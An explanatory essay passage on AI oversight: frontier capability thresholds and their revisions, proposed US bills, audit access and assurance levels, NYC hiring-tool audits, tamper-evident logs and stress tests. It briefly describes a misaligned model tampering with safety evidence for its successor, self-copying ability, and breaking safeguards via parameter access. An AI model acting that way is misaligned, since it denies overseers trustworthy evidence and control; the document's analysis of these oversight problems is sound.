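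The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the same idea for medical AI, but its own reviewers make the decision. A device maker normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for makers who want to retrain their software often, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes each intended change, how the maker will make and test it, and the benefits and risks.

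Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans from one make of scanner. Its plan allows retraining for a second make, provided that the new version finds at least 92% of the strokes in a set of scans the company kept out of training. A version that meets this threshold can go to hospitals without another application to the FDA. The company would have to apply again to use the software on children, because the plan doesn't mention them.

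A plan like this sets the evidence, the criterion and the consequence before anyone knows the results. The FDA's version is stronger than the EU's version for credit models because someone outside the company reads the plan first. Both require the developer to know roughly what will change, but frontier model developers often learn what a new model can do only after training it.

### Capability thresholds

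Frontier AI companies define many of their checkpoints by what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The company tests each new model, judges whether it has crossed a threshold, and chooses safeguards accordingly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons. It crosses the higher one (CB-2) if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed that model between the two, though the company made this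 judgement "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, participants used the model on research tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders scored their reports and estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. On the virus task, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was bad at telling which ideas were new.

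Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wants to know what result would have shown that it had. Readers cannot tell whether 5 out of 10 for feasibility or 30 working days would have been enough. Anthropic chose this vagueness because tests specified in advance could miss new dangers or be triggered too early. In 2024 it stopped relying on such tests and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. This leads to better-informed decisions if the people deciding are careful and honest, but it also makes their mistakes harder for others to spot.

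The other doubt is whether the tests will give enough warning. Each new model does moderately better than the last, and Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now hold these models back, but is not convinced that the tests will reveal this in advance. If feasibility scores went 2, 3, 3 and then 8, testers would catch the 8, even though the earlier scores gave no warning. They would miss a model that scored 3 with their methods and 8 with a technique that users discovered a month after release. A checkpoint before release is not enough for that case, so the company would also need a trigger for retesting when someone finds a better way to use the model.

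Crossing CB-2 would not necessarily stop a release. In response, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to more uses and to advise governments on the most worrying routes to a weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February rewrite, describes a similarly mild consequence for crossing the threshold on automated AI research, where the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals on its own published list.

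### When a company can move its own threshold

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The obvious objection is that a company can pass its own checkpoint by moving the threshold. Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions, and several of them eased a requirement or narrowed a threshold:

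| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An early ability to copy itself and survive unaided would prompt more tests of a model, but no longer automatically stronger safeguards | It no longer thought the ability, at that level, called for them |
| October 2024 | Up to six months could pass between full rounds of tests, instead of three | Teams had rushed, at the expense of better tests |
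| May 2025 | Its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do it, and the main dangers did not depend on theft |
| February 2026 | It withdrew its promise to keep risks acceptable regardless of what competitors did | If it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace |
| May 2026 | It reworded the CB-2 threshold | The new wording better matched the danger it had in mind |
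| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress in AI would not count as crossing the AI research threshold, however much AI contributed | The threshold was meant to catch runaway acceleration |

The February change was the largest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The company now commits to delaying a model only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though it says it might also pause in other cases.

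Some of these reasons are good. The first thresholds, set in 2023, were guesses about models that did not exist yet, and a company that could never revise them would still be relying on those guesses. Anthropic also made some of its rules stricter. It added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and, from April 2026, let the Trust request outside reviews. But the timing of the changes is sometimes awkward. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

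The CB-2 revision is hard to judge. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model that can substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new threshold sounds higher, but nobody outside Anthropic can show that a particular model would have crossed the old one and not the new.

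The AI research threshold is openly disputed. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed it, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Under the current version, written in July, AI crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it contributes to a dramatic acceleration of progress, such as a doubling of its rate. In November METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz strongly objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. METR's estimate doesn't settle the matter, because AI could make research far faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, as long as overall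 progress was not accelerating. Anthropic may be applying the definition correctly, but it wrote that definition itself four months earlier.

California's SB 53 helps only a little here, because a large developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

### Models at work before their release

A model can also do a lot of work before it reaches a release checkpoint. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during pre-release testing. At this stage, someone could steal a model, and a model with bad goals could already act on them.

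A worse problem, which Anthropic's own policy identifies, is that a model used widely inside an AI company might get the chance to influence the next model's training and interfere with the evidence about whether that next model is safe. The people at the release checkpoint would then be relying on test results that an untrustworthy model had helped produce.

The policy deals with this partly through reporting. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than the models it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months that review past decisions to use such models internally. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment, so the company has an earlier checkpoint. But the public may learn about the decision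 only after staff have been using the model for weeks.

Lawmakers could require a checkpoint before internal use. Developers have to run a model to test it, so the checkpoint would probably need stages, with a small team testing the model on isolated computers before anyone else in the company could use it. Even this carries risk. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

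### Approval before release in the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for regulating AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. None of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Stronger state laws would stay in force.

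Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that trains its own more powerful successors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government could stop a model but would have no fixed criterion for doing so. Both bills leave testing to independent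 organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, responds to both objections to company thresholds. The government would set the safety standards, so a developer could not loosen them. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable, and could impose human oversight requirements that would effectively ban fully automated AI research.

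A government checkpoint needs enough skilled people to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting in June on an earlier blueprint for such a system, argued that the checkpoint would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could keep up with every frontier release. It suggested that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since they would have only about five frontier companies to cover. It also recommended making developers liable for severe harms, so that they would face consequences even when the assessors missed something.

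The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. At that pace, it would release about seven more models before government evaluators had to test one.

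## Audits and the access auditors need

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion. Its value depends heavily on what the auditor can see, and evaluators who worked inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could see a great deal that outsiders cannot. An audit can supply the evidence for a checkpoint, but it cannot by itself stop a system from being used. If an auditor finds that Larkfield's model overestimates defaults among self-employed people by more than Larkfield's own standard allows, Larkfield can still use the model.

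### Who carries out an audit

In an internal audit, a company's own employees examine the system. In a commissioned audit, the company pays an outside firm to examine it. In an independent audit, the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor, who might be a regulator, a journalist or a university researcher. ProPublica's study of COMPAS was an independent audit. People use "third-party audit" for both commissioned and independent audits, but a firm that Larkfield pays has a reason to please the company, because it probably hopes to be hired again.

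Internal auditors usually have more access to an AI system than outside auditors but less freedom to criticise it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless argues for more internal auditing, because outsiders tend to arrive after a company has deployed a system, when it may already have harmed people, and they often see only its outputs. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, accepted that a company's interests influence outside experts less, and they wanted internal audits to produce documents that outside auditors could use later.

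Their framework has five stages, and much of the later work on AI auditing builds on it. In the first stage, scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for, which principles the company has committed to, and whom the system might harm. They hardly examine the model at this point. At Larkfield, they would ask who might be wrongly refused a loan and how that would harm them.

In the next stage, mapping, the auditors list the people who worked on the system, interview them, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how a design could fail and which failures matter most. The interviews are important because decisions that are sensible individually can cause harm when combined. The vendor had good reason to treat missed payments as a warning sign, and Larkfield had good reason to use credit bureau records, but together these decisions meant that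 a mistake by Ruth's bank counted against her.

The auditors then collect documents, such as model cards and records of the training data. These are often scattered between teams or missing, and the auditors may make the product team write the missing ones. In the testing stage, the auditors test for the risks they ranked highest. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles from the start and recommend what to do, which may be to abandon the product.

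Raji and colleagues illustrate the framework with two invented products. One is a tool that screens families for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. Accuracy figures can't show which mistake is worse, so the auditors have to get the company to state its values. The other is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The stakes are low, but during mapping the auditors find that the booth may fail people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people.

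These examples show how the stages work, but they don't show whether companies that follow them cause less harm. Management can also ignore the final report. A lender that buys its model may not even be able to complete an internal audit. Larkfield's auditors, for example, could interview every employee and still have no right to open the vendor's file.

### What each level of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four types of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. Auditors of Larkfield's model could submit applications from 10,000 invented applicants and see the results, or submit Ruth's application without the missed payment to establish whether that payment made the difference in her case.

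Auditors can find faults by querying the model, but they cannot rule out others with a limited number of queries. For example, the model might badly overestimate the risk for self-employed people who moved house last month and apply after midnight, and auditors may not think to test that combination. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

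Grey-box access adds a partial view of a model's internals, such as some of a neural network's activations. For Larkfield's model, this might be the raw score from the trees before other software changes it. Suppose Larkfield had added a rule that raises the estimate by two points for certain postcodes. An auditor who could only query the model would see the final figure and might attribute the increase to the trees, but one who also had the raw score could establish that the rule caused it.

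White-box access lets the auditor see the whole model, including its parameters. The auditor could then find every question in the 800 trees that uses the hour of application, work out the most that the hour could change the score in each tree, and add up these maximums. The total is an upper limit on how much the hour could change any applicant's score, including applicants nobody tested.

Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a large language model, and interpretability research has not yet made up for that. White-box access still helps auditors, who can train the model a little further to see whether dangerous abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. They can also calculate which small changes to a prompt would do most to break the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by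 working with models whose parameters were public.

The fourth type, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the company built and uses the system, such as its code, training data, documents and internal test results. Auditors may also interview staff. This access could show where a fault came from. The vendor's records might show that only 1% of the 400,000 past borrowers were self-employed, or that an employee had reported the error for this group before the vendor sold the model. The 800 trees contain neither fact. An ombudsman would want to know whether the vendor made an honest mistake or ignored a warning.

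However, queries are often enough to find serious problems. Raji and colleagues cite an outside audit that used only the outputs of commercial facial analysis systems and found far higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. If the standard concerns how a system treats different groups, good test data may matter more than access to the parameters.

When Google lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was right that code alone can be a poor guide, since reading the 800 trees in a loan model is a poor way to find out who gets loans. But an auditor with white-box access can also run the model, and so can still test its inputs and outputs.

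Companies' worry about leaks is more reasonable. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the developer's computers without copying the model's parameters, or bringing them into a secure room on site under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, but treaties authorize those inspections. An AI auditor without legal backing has to accept whatever access the company offers.

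### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in an audit of a leading AI company:

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests and interviews with key staff | There are no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
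| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the audited model is the deployed one | The company was not careless or selective in the areas sampled |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Continuous monitoring and review of major decisions as they happen | The conclusion is very likely true, unless the company is deceiving the auditors in a sophisticated way |
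| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus computing hardware and short-notice visits to facilities | Several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was immediately feasible. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. With significant investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were uncertain about both. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

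By one rough estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A frontier developer could easily pay this. Even the cheapest audit would be a serious expense for a lender the size of Larkfield, though auditing 800 decision trees should take much less work than auditing a frontier model.

One sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An audit at this level can miss abilities that take skill to bring out, and it will not catch a company that hides something, so a hurried reader could wrongly take this conclusion as proof that the system is safe.

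An audit's findings can also be correct for the system it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The auditors may test a well-guarded public chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally. Engineers may relax a filter after the audit. Or the public product may have excellent security while the model's parameters sit on a poorly protected server. Larkfield could have the same problem if an auditor approved its model in March and Larkfield lowered the cut-off from 8% to 6% in April. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and they want those conclusions to lapse automatically if the assumptions stop being true.

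Several of the paper's authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI models and would gain business if companies adopted the proposal. But they also criticise their own field, reporting that most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users and that assessments are usually one-off. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach even AAL-1.

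### New York's audits of hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have them independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tools.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a discrimination case under other laws.

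Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 students to look for these audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then verified the findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. In total they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

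The other employers did not necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer judges whether its use of the tool meets any of these conditions. One employer may need an audit while another using identical software does not. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that the law does not cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

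Employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. When an employer has published nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

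The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results had a strong reason to decide that the law did not cover them. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old.

The law regulates employers, but most employers rent their tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically can't see the vendor's training data or how the tool works. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let auditors decide how they access the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An auditor can therefore calculate the ratios from a table of past outcomes without running the tool.

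The city's enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of these never reached the department.

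The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include handling complaints better and, where appropriate, interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools. That should help with published audits. To catch an employer that wrongly decided it needed no audit, the department would have to examine employers that have published nothing. It would usually need a complaint to do so, and the applicant who could complain may not know the tool exists.

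### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. As an example of this problem in another field, Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found fabricated data from both third-party auditors and the companies they audited.

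Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and working for the companies they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would make it less risky for an auditor to be honest, but the company would keep a lot of influence if it still decided what to show the auditor.

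Larkfield, for example, could ask an auditor only whether the model predicts defaults accurately overall. The auditor might truthfully answer yes without examining the error for self-employed people or how Larkfield chose its cut-off. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

A company can also control what anyone else learns from an audit. Brundage and colleagues write that when outsiders use non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment, usually under contracts the public never sees. A company can reasonably correct factual errors and remove trade secrets before publication. If it can also suppress the conclusion, the audit may improve its product but does nothing for accountability, because the findings don't reach anyone who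 could hold the company to account.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. A company needs rules about sensitive information, but an evaluator needs to hear things the company would prefer to keep private. A contract could state in advance what employees may tell the evaluator and protect those who keep to it. This would leave much less to dispute later, although the underlying conflict would remain.

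### Logs that reveal tampering

Some researchers hope that technology can reduce how much auditors have to take on trust. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log of every important event in a system's life, including training, tests, approvals, deployment and later changes. Each entry contains a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash:

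h_n = H(r_n, h_{n−1})

Here r_n is the new record, h_{n−1} is the previous hash, and H is a function whose output changes completely if even one character of its input changes. Suppose entry 40 records that the vendor replaced Larkfield's model in June. If someone later changes the date to October, the hash of entry 40 and every hash after it will no longer match. An auditor can find the alteration by recalculating the chain.

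A company that controls the whole log could rewrite an old entry and then recalculate every hash after it. To prevent this, the company would have to regularly deposit its latest hash with someone else, such as a regulator or timestamping service, who would learn nothing about the model from the hash.

In one of the paper's examples, an invented bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The log would show which version was running, which instructions it had, and who approved them. It would not show why the chatbot gave that advice, because it records the order of events and not their causes. Ojewale and colleagues also ask who should control access to such logs. They built a small prototype to show that the idea is practical, but have not tested it on a real dispute.

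A log protects only what somebody recorded, and developers often leave out what an auditor would most want. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 public software projects that showed some concern for responsible AI and found that developers did not log fairness measures or explanations such as SHAP values. These projects may not be typical of lenders, but if Larkfield's vendor never measured the error for self-employed people, even an unalterable log will not contain it.

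### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) applies these proofs to a financial institution that has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model, but wants to keep the model secret.

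For Larkfield, the vendor would first publish a hash of the approved model. After Ruth complained, it would produce a proof that it holds a secret model w, matching that hash, for which

C(x, w) = y

where C is the scoring calculation, x is Ruth's application and y is 11%. The ombudsman's software could check the proof without seeing a single tree. The vendor could then do the same for her application without the missed payment, and the ombudsman would get a reliable rerun without learning the trade secret. But the vendor would need to have kept the old model, because nobody can rebuild a model from its hash.

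The method works for fairly small models. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested it on a credit-risk network with about 7,800 parameters and on image models with up to 3.5 million, for which each proof took about eight seconds. That is far slower than running the model, but fast enough to check an occasional complaint. Proofs are much harder for large language models, which have billions of parameters. The proof also applies to a version of the model with slightly rounded numbers, which could matter to an applicant very close to the cut-off.

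A larger problem is that the proof covers the model the vendor committed to, which may not be the one Larkfield uses every day. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests. A dishonest lender could prove things about an approved model and score real applicants with another. The researchers suggest addressing this with secure hardware that reports which software is running, or with a chained log of every application and its score. Someone would still have to trust the hardware or check that the log is complete.

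The proof also doesn't show whether the approved model works well or whether the data are accurate. If the vendor had supplied one with Ruth's refusal, it would have confirmed that the model processed her data correctly, but it wouldn't have revealed her bank's mistake in that data.

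## Stress tests and what they reveal

Proof that the vendor scored Ruth using the approved model would not show how that model behaves in a recession. One way to find out is a stress test, which runs the model under harder or different conditions and compares the results with what the model is supposed to do. Stress tests are attractive for black boxes because the testers do not have to understand the 800 trees.

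### Accuracy tests, red-teaming and fire drills

An ordinary accuracy test uses cases that resemble the training data. Developers usually set aside a random part of their examples, train the model on the rest and count its errors on the examples they set aside. Suppose Larkfield's vendor held back 40,000 loans from the same years as its training loans, and the model predicted that 5.0% of those borrowers would default when 5.1% did. That result is good evidence that the model will predict the default rate well for future borrowers who resemble past ones, but very little evidence that it will do so for other borrowers.

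Red-teaming is an open-ended search for failures, by people or by other programs. It can find problems that nobody had listed, but the results depend on the searchers' skill and how much time they have. A stress test has fixed conditions, so the vendor can repeat it on the next version and compare the results. The two work well together. If a red team finds that the estimate jumps for people who moved house last month, the vendor can turn this into a stress test with 5,000 such applications.

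Other tests examine the organisation around the model. Larkfield's managers could announce one morning that the model was down and see whether staff could still process applications by hand. This would be useful, but it would not test the model itself.

### Why equally accurate models fail differently

Accuracy tests miss some failures because of underspecification, which means that the training data do not determine which rule a model learns. The standard account is by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It goes roughly like this:

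1. Training software searches an enormous set of possible rules for one that makes few errors on the data.
2. As Rudin also noted, many different rules make about equally few errors, both on the training data and on similar data held back for testing.
3. These rules can disagree about cases that the data hardly cover.
4. The software returns one of them for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as the random numbers with which training began.
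5. An ordinary accuracy test cannot tell a good choice from a bad one, because the rules get the same score on it.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate

β − 1/D

where β measures how quickly infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. If infections grow by 0.1 a day, β could be 0.3 with D at 5 days, or β could be 0.2 with D at 10 days. Both fit the early data perfectly. But the first pair implies that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies about 15%. Some of the pairs that D'Amour and colleagues tried gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

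Something similar could happen at Larkfield. Suppose that in good years, people with high card balances are mostly the same people who have recently changed jobs. One model might rely on balances and another on job changes, and they would predict defaults equally well. In a recession, employers might lay off their newest staff first, and the two models would then give very different results.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers trained 50 neural networks to recognise photographs, using the same data and code and changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On ordinary photographs the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so they seemed interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Some networks did much worse than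 others, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting which.

A larger model scored higher on pixelated photographs, averaging 55.5%, but its copies still varied far more on some distorted photographs than on ordinary ones. Both models are now old. The researchers found the same pattern in a medical system that screens retinal photographs for eye disease. Ten versions performed similarly on the usual test but differently on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

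Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading clue that improves a model's score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Any well-trained model would learn to use the ink, since it predicts cancer in the training data. With underspecification, a better rule may be available without any loss of accuracy, and a stress test can help the developer choose it. But if the vendor retrains on the same loans with a different seed, it has to run the stress test again.

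*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) reports that in medical imaging, if results vary by just 1% between seeds, one method has to beat another by more than 3 percentage points before anyone can be confident that it is better. Most existing papers report smaller differences or use test sets that are too small. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models. This suggests that lenders could take a shortcut by looking first at the applicants on whom two equally accurate models disagree.

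### Three stress tests for Larkfield

D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test, all of which Larkfield could use. Testers can change the population or conditions the data come from, look at one group separately, or alter individual inputs and see whether the output changes.

The vendor trained the model on loans from good years. To test the model for a recession, Larkfield buys the records of 5,000 loans that another lender made in 2007, just before the financial crisis. The model predicts that 6% of these borrowers will default, but 11% did. Larkfield then sorts the borrowers by predicted risk. If those with the highest estimates still defaulted most often, the model ranks borrowers correctly and its estimates are only too low, so Larkfield can scale them up. If the ranking is wrong, scaling won't help, and Larkfield needs another way to make lending decisions when a recession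 starts.

The vendor should also train five versions with different seeds, since boosting software often uses a random part of the data for each tree. Suppose all five are equally accurate on recent loans, but their predicted default rates for the 2007 borrowers range from 6% to 12%. Then the data from good years did not determine how the model would behave in a bad one, and the prediction Larkfield gets depends on which seed the vendor happened to use.

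Old loans are an imperfect substitute for future ones, and some of the 300 variables may not have existed in 2007. Larkfield could instead simulate a recession by cutting every applicant's income by 10% and raising their card balances. This would show how the model responds, but not whether the response is right, because nobody knows which of these imaginary borrowers would default.

Simulations can still be informative. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tested medical image models on simulated images, such as a scan altered to look as if it came from a different scanner. The simulations correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every comparison between scanners, and in 83% of comparisons between patients of different recorded sex. The researchers could check these predictions against real images, but Larkfield would have to wait for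 a real recession to do the same.

**A new group of applicants.** Larkfield wants to lend to people who moved to Britain in the past year and have almost no credit record here. It lends £500 each to 1,000 of them, whatever the model's estimate, and waits to see how many default. Suppose the model predicts that 13% will default and only 6% do. The model is then treating a missing record as a bad one, and its 8% cut-off would shut out many people who would have repaid. If far more people defaulted than the model predicted, Larkfield was about to lend to people who could not afford it. Even if the average is right, Larkfield still has to check whether the model can distinguish newcomers who are likely to repay from those who are not, because a model that estimated 6% for everyone would also pass. The test is fairly expensive, since 60 defaults could cost Larkfield £30,000.

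**Small changes that should not matter.** Larkfield takes 10,000 past applications, changes the hour on each from 2 p.m. to 11 p.m., and runs them through the model again. If 400 applicants go from acceptance to refusal, the hour alone can decide the outcome for 4% of the applications. This test is quick because Larkfield doesn't have to wait for anyone to repay. But somebody has to decide what should not matter. If people who apply late at night do default more often, the vendor can reply that the model is working correctly, and Larkfield has to decide whether it is willing to refuse people for applying late.

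Larkfield could also add one false missed payment to the records of 10,000 applicants it accepted. If it would then have refused 1,500 of them, a single mistake by a bank is enough to lose 15% of successful applicants their loans. Larkfield might respond by asking people just above the cut-off to check their credit records before it makes a final decision. That would have given Ruth a chance to find the error in time, although the test could not have revealed that her missed payment was false.

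### The Epic sepsis model

Using a model in a new hospital can also be a stress test. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

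Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis, and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, it missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

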